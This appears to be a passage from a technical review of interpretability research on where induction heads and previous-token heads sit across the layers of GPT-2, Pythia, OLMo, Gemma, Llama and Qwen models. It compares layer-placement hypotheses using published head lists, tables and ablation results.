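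Head L1H4 attends from the newest "param" to "size", the word that followed the previous "param". This is induction, and it probably relies on L0H2 as its previous-token head. In the function's definition, L1H4 also copies information about "size" to the comma after it. Here it acts as a fuzzy previous-token head, attending to the last few tokens rather than only the last one. L2H0 then carries that information from the comma to "files". Finally, L3H0 and L3H6 use the information about "size" at both the newest "param" and "files" to find "files" and copy it to the output.

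The layers of these heads don't fit a simple rule. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in the last layer of their attention-only models. This model matches that result if we count the heads that copy the answer as its induction heads, but not if we count L1H4, which is far below the last layer at relative depth 0.33. The previous-token heads also don't all lie below the induction heads, since L2H0 acts as a previous-token head and is above L1H4.

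The explanation covers only part of the model's behaviour. On a harder version of the task, the full model chose the right argument 56 per cent of the time. With only the eight heads the researchers identified left intact, it did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent by chance. The task doesn't always need four layers, since a three-layer model with MLPs could do it, although a three-layer attention-only model could not.

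L1H4 also plays its two roles outside docstrings. In a follow-up study, researchers classified about 5 million of its attention patterns from 5,000 texts in the training data. Attention to the last few tokens was the most common type they could identify, though many patterns fitted none of their categories. They then made the head attend only to the start token at the position where it mattered. The share of correct predictions fell from 93 to 25 per cent on prompts that called for induction, and from 100 to 80 per cent on prompts that called for attention to recent tokens. On the recent-token prompts, the average probability of the right answer also fell, from 0.87 to 0.40.

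The current token strongly affects what L1H4 does. The head performs induction when "param" or certain line breaks recur, and it usually attends to recent tokens at a comma. For most other words the researchers tried, such as "lemon", it attended only to the start token, even when the word had occurred before. A test on repeated random tokens consists mostly of words like these, so L1H4 would probably get a low prefix-matching score. Scans based on that score, including Olsson and colleagues' scan, could therefore miss specialised induction heads in lower layers and make induction look more concentrated near the top than it is.

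## Induction heads in the GPT-2 and Pythia families

The small attention-only models of the previous section have their induction heads in the last layer, but in full-size models the strongest induction heads are near the middle or well below it, depending on the model family. In deeper OpenAI GPT-2 models, the strongest heads are in later layers, roughly in proportion to the total number of layers. In EleutherAI's Pythia models, for which fewer measurements exist, they are in about the same early layers regardless of the model's depth.

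### From six layers to forty

Olsson and colleagues were the first to report that induction heads form earlier in the network in larger models. Besides their small models, they examined six larger ones with 4, 6, 10, 16, 24 and 40 layers and between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. Most induction heads are below about layer 12 in the 24-layer model and below about layer 20 in the 40-layer model.

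That doesn't distinguish between the three hypotheses, because heads fixed at layer 5 would lie in the first half of both models, and so would heads fixed at 40 per cent of the depth. The positions appear only in plots, and for models with more than 100 heads the plots highlight a random sample of 100, weighted towards high scores. That is about 6 per cent of the 1,600 heads in the 40-layer model.

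The two series also differ in more than depth. The six-layer model in the larger series has the same width and the same 12 heads per layer as the small six-layer model with MLPs, but it was trained on an improved dataset and on well over 100 billion tokens, compared with about 10 billion for the small models. Some heads in the larger series can also attend only within a fixed window of recent tokens. If induction heads form earlier even in this six-layer model, something other than depth must be responsible. Olsson and colleagues describe the shift only for the series as a whole, so we can't tell whether it occurs in this model.

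### First scans of public models

Tom Lieberum looked for induction heads in public models and described the results in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. Lieberum used their definition, which requires both prefix matching and copying, and tested the models on a long passage from Harry Potter with its first paragraph repeated.

In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI family, Lieberum found potential induction heads "mostly starting in the mid-depth region". Two examples are head 20 in layer 21 of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL (relative depth 0.45) and head 0 in layer 12 of the 32-layer GPT-Neo-2.7B (relative depth 0.39). In both heads, nearly every token in the second copy of a repeated paragraph attends to the token that followed it in the first copy.

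Lieberum places the earliest induction heads near the middle layers, whereas Olsson and colleagues place most of theirs below the middle. The model families may differ, but the tests also differ. A test that uses repeated prose can also pick up heads that match phrases or meanings, which may sit in higher layers.

Neel Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* measured the prefix-matching score of every head in about 40 open models, including small models that Nanda trained for interpretability research, some of them attention-only. It presents the scores as a heatmap for each model, with layers along one axis and heads along the other. Using the same test for every model makes the families easier to compare, but the heatmaps show colours rather than numerical scores, so they provide no averages or ranges to compare with the predictions.

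### Twelve models and the top 2 per cent

Yin and Steinhardt scanned seven Pythia models with 6 to 32 layers, the four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers, and Meta's 32-layer Llama 2 7B. They averaged each head's induction score over 1,000 sequences, each made of 50 random tokens followed by a copy. They took the top 2 per cent of heads in each model, which is about 1 head in Pythia-70M, the smallest model, and 24 in GPT-2 XL.

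One study found that induction heads generally appear in early-middle layers. It compared them with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find function-vector heads, the researchers took prompts with ten worked examples and shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The heads that raised this probability most were slightly deeper in the models than induction heads.

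Induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlap. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But a typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, so a looser cutoff for induction heads would include some function-vector heads and raise the induction heads' average layer.

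Yin and Steinhardt followed the Pythia models through training and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, comparable to those of dedicated induction heads, but later lost them. Since function-vector heads are deeper on average, a scan early in training might find induction heads in higher layers than a scan of the finished model.

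"Early-middle" is too broad to test the hypotheses, because it could apply to heads at a fifth of the model's depth or at nearly half of it. Yin and Steinhardt show the exact layers only in plots.

### The five strongest heads in six models

Wang lists the five heads with the highest induction scores in each of six models. Each test prompt has a start token, 128 random tokens and a copy of those tokens, and the score averages over 32 such prompts. Taken literally, Wang's formula uses only the last three positions of each 257-token prompt, or 96 attention weights per head. That is enough to identify heads that consistently attend to the right token, but it might rank heads with similar scores in the wrong order. The repeated sequence is always 128 tokens long, so a head that chooses where to attend by position alone could also score highly.

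In the table below, the layers of the five heads come from Wang's list, and the other figures are calculated from that list. The last column is the distance from the lowest to the highest of the five heads, as a share of the distance from the first layer to the last.

| Model | Layers in the model | Layers of the five heads | Mean layer | Median layer | Mean relative depth | Median relative depth | Share of depth spanned |
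|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 7, 9, 11, 12, 18 | 11.4 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 16, 16, 17, 19, 22 | 18.0 | 17 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 12 | 6, 6, 8, 8, 8 | 7.2 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4, 4, 5, 5, 8 | 5.2 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 3, 5, 5, 6, 13 | 6.4 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

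The GPT-2 induction heads stay close to the middle of the network. As the number of layers triples from 12 to 36, their mean layer also triples, from 6 to 18. In Pythia, adding 20 layers raises the mean by only 1.2, and the median stays at layer 5.

We can test this by using the mean layer, or the mean relative depth, of induction heads in each family's 12-layer model to predict where they sit in its deeper models.

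| Model | Fixed-layer prediction | Relative-depth prediction | Actual mean layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 6.0 | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 6.0 | 19.1 | 18.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 5.2 | 14.7 | 6.4 |

For GPT-2, the relative-depth prediction is about one layer too high in both cases, while the fixed-layer prediction is 5 layers too low in the first and 12 in the second. For Pythia, the fixed-layer prediction is off by about one layer and the relative-depth prediction by eight. Lieberum's example from GPT-2 XL fits the GPT-2 pattern, since layer 21 is a little below the middle of the model's 48 layers and far above layer 6.

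In the GPT-2 family, the distance between induction heads and the output also grows with model size rather than staying fixed. On average, the heads are 5 layers below the last layer in GPT-2 small, 11.6 in GPT-2 medium and 17 in GPT-2 large.

### How much depends on single heads

With only five heads per model, one unusual head can shift the mean layer. In Pythia-2.8B, L13H24 is seven layers above the next highest head, and without it the mean falls from 6.4 to 4.75. Pythia-160M has a similar outlier, L8H2, and without it the mean is 4.5. The outliers account for most of the small rise in the mean between the two Pythia models, since the means of the other four heads differ by only 0.25 layers.

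The contrast between families doesn't depend on one head either. If any one of the five heads is left out, the mean relative depth stays between 0.49 and 0.53 in GPT-2 large and between 0.15 and 0.23 in Pythia-2.8B. The two models have similar numbers of layers (36 and 32), but the lowest of the five heads in GPT-2 large is in layer 16, above the highest of the five in Pythia-2.8B.

The small number of models weakens this comparison. In the 12-layer models, the mean head positions for GPT-2 and Pythia are less than one layer apart, so the evidence that Pythia behaves differently at greater depth comes almost entirely from Pythia-2.8B. Wang examined one training run of each model, so we don't know how far the heads would move if EleutherAI trained Pythia-2.8B again from different starting weights.

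There is also some doubt about whether Pythia-160M, on which the Pythia predictions rest, has an induction circuit. Venkatesh (2026) concludes in *Architecture, Not Scale* that it has no measurable one, because its loss on a repeated pair of random tokens was higher than random guessing would give. But a model that copies can still have a loss that high if it makes confident wrong predictions on meaningless text. Wang avoids this problem by comparing the loss on the first block with the loss on its copy. Pythia-160M's loss was 24.6 on the first block and 7.3 on the copy, so it clearly used the earlier text. Wang's test also repeats a full block, which gives the model more to match than a single pair.

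### Do the heads spread out?

Wang selects the five strongest heads in every model, so the shares of depth in the table are comparable across sizes. Five heads placed at random would span about two-thirds of the depth on average. In all six models, the selected heads span less than half the depth, so they cluster.

In the GPT-2 family, the share of model depth that the five heads span goes from 0.18 to 0.48 and back to 0.17, so it shows no consistent trend as models get deeper. The 0.48 is for GPT-2 medium and is largely due to L18H5. The other four heads span 0.22 of the depth.

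In Pythia, the five strongest heads span layers 4 to 8 in the 12-layer model and layers 3 to 13 in the 32-layer model. The range grows from 4 layers to 10, which fits the simplest form of the spreading hypothesis. As a share of depth, however, the range shrinks slightly, and without the head in the highest layer of each model, it is about a tenth of the depth in both. The strongest Pythia heads therefore support a fixed centre with perhaps some widening around it, but the widening depends heavily on one head.

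Weaker heads could still be spread across layers in ways that a list of five doesn't show. Xu identified induction circuits of 3 to 11 heads in models with up to about a billion active parameters, including 11 of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M, so five is a reasonable number for small models but may be too few for larger ones. Venkatesh removed heads from Pythia models one at a time and needed to remove 22 to destroy 80 per cent of the copying in the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, and 28 in the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B. As a share of all heads, this fell from 5.7 to 2.7 per cent. Venkatesh describes the larger circuit as more distributed, meaning that it includes more heads, though they could all be in the same few layers.

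A high attention score also doesn't mean that a head is important. When Wang switched off the five heads in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, the models copied almost as well as before. The table therefore shows where the clearest attention patterns are, but not everywhere that copying happens.

### Width instead of depth

Models in both families get wider as they get deeper, but at different rates. Multiplying heads per layer by head size, both given in Yin and Steinhardt, gives the width of the residual stream. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are both 768 dimensions wide, but GPT-2 large is 1,280 wide and Pythia-2.8B, with four fewer layers, is 2,560 wide. A wider layer has room for more heads and more information, so a wide model might fit its copying circuit into fewer layers. In that case, Pythia's heads would sit in early layers because of its width, and we could learn little about the effects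 of depth or family from comparing it with GPT-2.

Pairs of Pythia models with the same number of layers could test this:

| Pair | Layers | Heads in each model | Width of the smaller model | Width of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 384 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 1,024 | 2,560 | 4,096 |

If greater width moves induction heads to earlier layers, they should appear earlier in the larger model of each pair. If only depth matters, they should appear in about the same layers in both. The two models in a pair have the same number of heads, so a top-2-per-cent rule, like a top-five rule, would select equal numbers from each.

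Yin and Steinhardt scanned all four models but write only that induction heads are in early-middle layers. Wang analysed the weights of Pythia-6.9B but lists no induction heads for it, because the computer had too little memory for the ablation experiments. Xu gives the number of heads in Pythia-410M's circuit, and Venkatesh gives the number of removals for Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. None of them reports layer numbers for both models in a pair, so their results don't separate the effects of width and depth.

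Some indirect evidence suggests that width is not the full explanation. GPT-Neo-2.7B has the same number of layers and the same width as Pythia-2.8B, and Lieberum reports that induction heads in the GPT-Neo models mostly start around the middle. This evidence is thin, because the only head Lieberum names in GPT-Neo-2.7B is in layer 12, and one of Pythia-2.8B's five strongest induction heads is in layer 13.

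GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M would make a cleaner comparison, because both have 24 layers with 16 heads of 64 dimensions each. On average, GPT-2 medium's five heads are at layer 11.4 and Pythia-2.8B's five are at layer 6.4. If Pythia-410M's strongest heads were also around layer 5 or 6, model shape could not explain the difference between the families.

### Position encoding

Some of GPT-2's induction heads appear to find their target using the model's learned position vectors, and other heads may need to do preparatory work for this method. Pythia uses rotary encoding and doesn't have learned position vectors.

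Wang offers a reason to expect such preparation. The weights of GPT-2 small suggest that heads in layers 1 and 2 read the position vectors strongly and that almost all other heads avoid them. An induction head in layer 6 would probably receive position information indirectly, through earlier heads. This could place induction heads a few layers higher, but it doesn't explain why the strongest ones in GPT-2 large are ten or more layers higher than those in GPT-2 small. To explain that gap, the preparation would have to take more layers in a deeper model.

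Induction may depend on position information in Pythia as well as in GPT-2. Wang looked for two directions in the residual stream that carry much information about position and little about the token, and deleted them at every layer. This removed 82 to 96 per cent of the induction gain in GPT-2 small, medium and large and in three Pythia models. Rotary models such as Pythia still build up some position information in the stream, which Wang had to estimate from their activations. The deletion also made the Pythia models much worse at predicting ordinary text, so some of the damage in those models may not be specific to induction.

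In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of position encoding. They trained five versions of GPT-2 small on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and multiplied the learned position vectors by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. Doubling the normal strength concentrated induction in fewer heads. The number of heads they counted as induction heads fell from 20 to 13, and the average score of those heads rose from 0.0024 to 0.0055. They describe no accompanying shift between layers, which would be needed to explain the difference between the GPT-2 and Pythia families.

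Other models give mixed evidence on whether rotary encoding leads to early induction heads. The models Olsson and colleagues studied supply position inside the attention step, as rotary encoding does, and the deepest of them have most of their induction heads in the first half of their layers. But *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that the strongest induction head in Google's Gemma-2-2B, which uses rotary encoding, is in layer 15 of 26, at relative depth 0.60. Rotary encoding therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that the strongest head is in an early layer, although it might still make early placement more likely in combination with something else.

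### Parallel attention and MLPs

In GPT-2, each layer's attention heads write to the residual stream before that layer's MLP reads from it. In Pythia, a layer's heads and MLP run in parallel on the same input, so the heads' output first reaches an MLP in the next layer.

Pythia's parallel layers make no difference to the basic circuit, because an induction head can read a previous-token head's output one layer later in either design. If an MLP has to process that output first, the induction head can still be one layer later in GPT-2, where the MLP in the previous-token head's own layer can do the processing. In Pythia, it has to be at least two layers later. On this reasoning, parallel layers should place Pythia's induction heads slightly higher than GPT-2's, but the measured ones are lower.

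MLPs also seem to provide only part of the input that induction heads read. Wang ranked the 12 heads in each layer of GPT-2 small by how strongly their weights connect them to earlier MLP neurons, and four of the five induction heads ranked in the bottom three of their layers. Still, switching off the 1,000 neurons with the strongest links to these heads reduced GPT-2 small's induction gain by about a fifth. Parallel layers could affect placement less directly, for example by changing what is easiest to learn during training, but none of these studies trained otherwise identical models with both designs.

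### Training data and training time

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, which includes code, scientific papers and books. Training on text with many exact repeats might favor copying in early layers, because later layers could then use the result.

EleutherAI trained GPT-Neo on the Pile, as it did Pythia, but GPT-Neo's learned position vectors and order of attention and MLP are like GPT-2's. In GPT-Neo-125M the five strongest heads have a mean relative depth of 0.65, and Lieberum's description of the larger GPT-Neo models resembles the GPT-2 pattern. If the Pile alone caused early placement, the heads in GPT-Neo should sit earlier, closer to where they are in Pythia. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of position encoding and layer design, because GPT-Neo and Pythia differ in both. GPT-Neo also limits attention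 in every second layer to a window of 256 tokens.

Training may affect where induction heads sit even when the architecture stays the same. In the GPT-2 small that Mistry and colleagues trained, induction scores were highest mainly in layers 6 to 9. In their GPT-2 medium, the larger scores were in layers closer to the input. OpenAI's GPT-2 medium doesn't show that shift, since its five strongest induction heads have a mean layer of 11.4, compared with 6.0 in OpenAI's GPT-2 small.

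We should be careful with this contrast, because the retrained models barely did induction. Their average scores were 0.0024 for the small model and 0.0012 for the medium one, on a scale where 1 would mean all attention went to the induction targets. Mistry and colleagues also counted a head as an induction head if, among tokens within ten positions of the earlier copy, it attended most to the token right after that copy, a much looser rule than Wang's. When they trained GPT-2 small on about 10 billion tokens of web text instead, the average score rose to 0.05. In the Wikitext-103 run, the heads stayed in the same layers while their scores rose, so even the weak scores may indicate where stronger heads would have formed.

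Training time could also matter because Yin and Steinhardt saw some heads change function during training. Pythia-2.8B may have had strong induction heads in its middle layers early in training that later became function-vector heads, leaving those in the early layers as the strongest. This change may have gone less far in GPT-2. This is a conjecture, but it can be tested because EleutherAI has published Pythia's weights from many points in training. If it is right, the five strongest induction heads of Pythia-2.8B should be in higher layers at around step 4,000 than in the finished model.

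## Previous-token heads in trained models

Researchers have mapped previous-token heads in far fewer models than induction heads. In the available evidence, many previous-token heads are in the lower layers, but some strong ones are past the middle of the network. This evidence covers GPT-2 small closely and several other models more briefly. It doesn't cover GPT-2 medium or GPT-2 large, where induction heads are in much higher layers than in GPT-2 small.

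### GPT-2 small

In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads count as previous-token heads under a loose definition. One researcher ran many prompts through the model and averaged each head's attention to the current token, the token one position back, two positions back, and so on. A head counted if its average was highest at one position back. This rule includes many heads that attend only loosely to recent tokens.

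To find the clearest cases, the researcher divided each head's second-highest average by its average at one position back. A low ratio means that the head strongly prefers the previous token to any other distance. The eleven heads with the lowest ratios are:

| Layer | Heads and their ratios |
|---|---|
| 1 | L1H0 (0.47) |
| 2 | L2H2 (0.33), L2H4 (0.46) |
| 3 | L3H3 (0.33), L3H7 (0.50), L3H2 (0.52) |
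| 4 | L4H11 (0.01) |
| 5 | L5H6 (0.18) |
| 6 | L6H8 (0.43) |
| 7 | L7H0 (0.45) |
| 8 | L8H7 (0.51) |

The previous-token heads have a median layer of 3, at relative depth 0.27, but they extend to layer 8. The five strongest induction heads are in layers 5 to 7, so L7H0 and L8H7 are too late in the model to provide input to any of them and must do something else.

L4H11 gives the previous token about 100 times as much attention as a token at any other distance. It also works differently from the weaker heads in earlier layers. L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 don't seem to find the previous token by looking up its position in GPT-2's learned position vectors. When the researcher averaged those vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions shared the same vector, the three heads' attention patterns barely changed.

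Previous-token heads get more precise information about position from the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Some heads in the lowest layers attend about evenly to all the tokens before the current one. Their output changes steadily along the text, and heads in later layers can use it to tell neighbouring positions apart.

L2H2 and five similar heads in layers 1 to 3 give higher scores to later tokens. That alone would favour the current token, but these heads also give low scores to tokens that match the current one. The previous token therefore gets the highest score, but only by a small margin.

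L4H11 instead gives a distinctly high score to the previous token, apparently by combining what those six heads wrote. When the researcher blurred the position information in the residual stream just before L2H2, that head's pattern broke down. The same change just before L4H11 had little effect on its pattern, which suggests that the earlier heads had already done most of the positional computation. L4H11 may also respond to content. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) split the head's weights into components and examined its attention from "went" to "John". Removing a few components, some of them linked to names, suppressed the attention to the previous token in that example.

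L4H11's output affects copying. When prompted to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", GPT-2 small gave "turtle" a 99 per cent probability after "ninja". The researcher then redirected L4H11 so that "pirate" would carry the information that "ninja" came before it, and doubled the head's output. The probability of "pirate" rose to 65 per cent, and "turtle" fell to 26 per cent.

A previous-token head can in principle sit in layer 0, but L4H11 depends on the layers below it. If the computation it depends on always takes about four layers, the best previous-token head should stay near layer 4 in deeper GPT-2 models. If the number of layers needed grows with model depth, the head should move to later layers along with the induction heads.

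### The most selective head in each model

Xu compared previous-token heads across several models by their selectivity, defined as the attention a head gives its target divided by what the target would get if attention were spread evenly. With one target in a 256-token sequence, this ratio cannot exceed 255, yet Xu reports values in the tens of thousands. Xu therefore probably divided by the average attention the head gave to the other positions. If so, a head that puts a share $p$ of its attention on the previous token has a selectivity of about $255\,p/(1-p)$. Raising $p$ from 99 to 99.9 per cent multiplies the score by about ten, so nearly identical heads can have very different scores.

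In each of three models, Xu found one head that is extremely selective for the previous token. Two are Pythia models, and the third has the same architecture as GPT-2 small but was trained on a different web text dataset.

| Model | Layers | Most selective head | Relative depth | Selectivity | Approximate share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 12 | L6H9 | 0.55 | 27,776 | 99.1% |
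| Pythia-160M | 12 | L3H2 | 0.27 | 81,792 | 99.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | L5H2 | 0.22 | 23,634 | 98.9% |

The last column gives $p$, calculated from Xu's scores. The L6H9 here is unrelated to L6H9 in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which is an induction head.

The previous-token heads in the two 12-layer models are three layers apart, compared with two layers apart in the Pythia models. Within Pythia, the fixed-layer hypothesis predicts layer 3 for the 24-layer model, and the relative-depth hypothesis predicts about layer 6. The head is in layer 5, slightly closer to the relative-depth prediction.

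Xu also counted previous-token heads among the heads whose outputs varied most with the text over the course of training. There were 9 among the top 30 in each of the two 12-layer models, while Pythia-410M had 14 among its top 30 and 25 among its top 80. The top 80 are the fairer comparison, because they are about the same share of Pythia-410M's 384 heads as the top 30 are of a 12-layer model's 144. The previous-token heads counted this way make up about 6 per cent of all heads in each of the three models. The larger model has more of them, but Xu doesn't list their layers, so we can't tell whether they are also more spread out across layers.

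Xu suggests that each model concentrates this function in a single near-perfect head. The pattern is less clear in three larger models, all with 16 layers: Pythia-1B and two models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo-1B and OLMoE (a mixture-of-experts model). Pythia-1B has two heads with a selectivity above a million, in layers 3 and 6, and OLMoE has three heads above 2,000, in layers 0, 6 and 8.

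According to Xu, previous-token specialists in these larger models are mostly in layers 0 to 3. Xu names four heads from each of the three models, and 7 of the 12 are in those layers. But the most selective heads in OLMo-1B (L11H10) and OLMoE (L8H10) are later, at relative depths of 0.73 and 0.53.

### The gap between the two kinds of head

The table shows how far the average induction head is above the most selective previous-token head. For GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the induction heads are Wang's five strongest. For the other models, they are Xu's, but Xu names only three of the 11 induction heads for Pythia-410M.

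| Model | Layers | Top previous-token head | Layers of the induction heads | Mean induction layer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | layer 4 | 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 12 | layer 6 | 7, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | layer 3 | 4, 4, 5, 5, 8 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | layer 3 | 4, 7, 7 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| OLMo-1B | 16 | layer 11 | 2, 4, 12 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
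| OLMoE | 16 | layer 8 | 5, 7, 9, 12 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | layer 5 | 7, 8, 11 | 8.7 | 3.7 |

In the 12-layer models, induction heads sit about two layers after the previous-token head. Both kinds of head sit later in the GPT-2-style model than in Pythia-160M, by nearly the same number of layers, as we would expect if induction heads tend to form in the layers soon after their input becomes available.

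The negative gap in OLMo-1B shows the limits of this measure. The model's two strongest induction heads, L2H11 and L4H12, come before layer 11, so they cannot use its output. Any previous-token heads they use must be in earlier layers, and Xu lists good candidates in layers 0 and 1. The previous-token heads seem to matter as a group. When Xu switched off the eight or nine most selective ones in each 16-layer model, accuracy on the induction test fell to between 0 and 0.3 per cent. It was already low, at 1.0 per cent in OLMo-1B and 4 to 5 per cent in the other two models.

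The gap between previous-token heads and induction heads grows with model depth in Pythia, from 2.2 layers to 3.0 and then 3.7. If it had grown in proportion to depth, it would have reached 3.0 and then 4.6. The evidence for any widening is weak, because the selection rules differ and most of Pythia-410M's induction heads are missing. If we use only the strongest induction head, the gap is one layer in Pythia-1B and three in Pythia-410M.

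In the 32-layer Pythia-2.8B, four of the five strongest induction heads are in layers 3 to 6, so they can be at most six layers above the previous-token heads that feed them. In the 36-layer GPT-2 large, the earliest of the five strongest induction heads is in layer 16. The previous-token heads that feed these five could be just below them, or they could be near layer 4, as in GPT-2 small, which would make the gap more than ten layers. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a gap of at least seven layers in a model that compresses keys and values, with previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5 and all five induction heads in layer 12.

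The gap can also change during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed the three 16-layer models through training. After about 6 billion tokens, Pythia-1B's two strongest induction heads were in layers 4 and 5. The layer 5 head later weakened, while a new one in layer 7 became strong. The average gap could therefore have grown without any change in the model's depth.

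Many previous-token heads also form too late to have been needed for induction to begin. OLMo-1B had three induction heads by 23 billion training tokens, but Xu, using a looser threshold for previous-token heads, did not count 30 of them until 117 billion.

### Three larger models

*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists every head that gives at least 10 per cent of its attention, on average, to the previous token in three models: Google's Gemma-7B, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The averages come from 500 long texts, each cut to 6,000 tokens. Random attention would give each token far less than 10 per cent, but many heads that pass this threshold still attend mostly to other tokens.

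| Model | Layers | Heads above the threshold | In the first quarter of layers | In the last quarter of layers | Three strongest heads (average attention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 39 | 22 | 7 | L0H7 (0.90), L19H13 (0.36), L13H3 (0.33) |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 50 | 17 | 12 | L0H2 (0.56), L14H26 (0.52), L1H20 (0.33) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 86 | 43 | 23 | L21H15 (0.70), L13H13 (0.66), L0H6 (0.66) |

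All three models have previous-token heads from the first layer to the last. They are more common in the early layers, especially in Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, where at least half are in the first quarter of the layers. But Qwen2.5-7B's strongest head is in layer 21, at relative depth 0.78.

The ranking also depends on the text. On random tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's L13H13 rises to 0.90 and overtakes L21H15, which reaches 0.84. In Llama-3-8B, L1H20 rises from 0.33 to 0.75 and overtakes both L0H2 and L14H26. A study that reports only the strongest head could therefore place it in layer 0 or layer 1 of Llama-3-8B, or in layer 13 or layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the test.

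### Late heads that carry intermediate results

Some previous-token heads have to come late in the model because they carry information that it computes only in higher layers. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found such heads while studying a task they call off-by-one addition. The prompt gives examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5 and then asks for 3+3, so the model has to answer 7 to follow the pattern.

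To find the heads responsible, they also ran the model on a prompt with correct sums. They inserted individual heads' outputs from that run into the off-by-one run and checked whether the answer moved from 7 back towards 6. They traced how information passed from one head to another by limiting which later parts of the model each change could affect.

Ye and colleagues propose that the model first computes the ordinary sum. At the equals sign in "1+1=3", it predicts 2. At the 3, a late previous-token head attends back to the equals sign and records the difference between the predicted and actual answers. When the model reaches the final equals sign, other heads attend to the earlier answers, retrieve the rule "add one" and apply it. The researchers call these function induction heads because they copy a rule much as ordinary induction heads copy a token. With 16 examples, Gemma-2-9B answered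 86 per cent of the off-by-one questions correctly. After the researchers replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the same heads' outputs from the prompt with correct sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time.

| Model | Layers | Previous-token heads | Relative depth | Function induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | layers 27–30 | 0.87–0.97 | layers 29–31 |
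| Llama-3-8B | 32 | layers 21–24 | 0.68–0.77 | layers 23–26 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | layer 29 | 0.94 | layers 30–31 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | layers 29–38 | 0.71–0.93 | layers 25–39 |

These heads are in late layers because they can record the difference only after the model has computed that 1+1 is 2. Their exact layer depends on more than the model's depth, since it ranges from 21 to 30 among the three 32-layer models. The previous-token heads are mostly in earlier layers than the function induction heads, but one of Gemma-2-9B's function induction heads, in layer 25, is earlier than all of the previous-token heads found and must get its input some other way.

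Most of these heads might not appear in a general survey, because Ye and colleagues chose them for their effect on one task and labelled them by where they attend at the positions that matter for that task. One of the seven in Llama-2-7B actually attends to the equals sign of a neighbouring example. Of the five in Llama-3-8B, only L21H7 is also on the list that Cheng and colleagues made from ordinary texts, although they tested an instruction-tuned version of the model.

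The common description of previous-token heads as sitting in early layers therefore fits general-purpose heads best. It holds for the strongest heads in GPT-2 small, the Pythia models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, but not for the general-purpose heads in OLMo-1B and Qwen2.5-7B. Heads that carry intermediate results can be close to the output.

### Learned and rotary positions

Rotary encoding removes one reason for a previous-token head to wait for earlier layers. It rotates each query and key by angles that depend on position, so every layer has direct access to the distance between two tokens. Cheng and colleagues found that in strong previous-token heads, the queries, the keys or both are nearly the same for every token before rotation. The match between positions $i$ and $j$ then depends almost entirely on their distance:

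$$\text{score}(i,j) \approx \sum_{l} A_l \cos\big(\theta_l\,(i-j) + \varphi_l\big)$$

Each $\theta_l$ is a fixed rotation speed, while the strengths $A_l$ and offsets $\varphi_l$ come from the head's nearly constant queries and keys. In a previous-token head, these waves must add up to a peak at a distance of one. In a common version of rotary encoding, the fastest waves turn by nearly one radian per token and the slowest by about 0.0001, so only the fast ones clearly separate neighbouring tokens.

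Removing the fast waves from Gemma-7B's L0H7 cut its attention to the previous token from 0.90 to 0.04, while removing the medium or slow waves made almost no difference. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) also describes a first-layer head in Gemma-7B that relies on the fast waves to find the previous token. Heads in much later layers can rely on them too. Removing the fast waves cut attention to the previous token from 0.52 to 0.08 in Llama-3-8B's L14H26 and from 0.70 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5-7B's L21H15.

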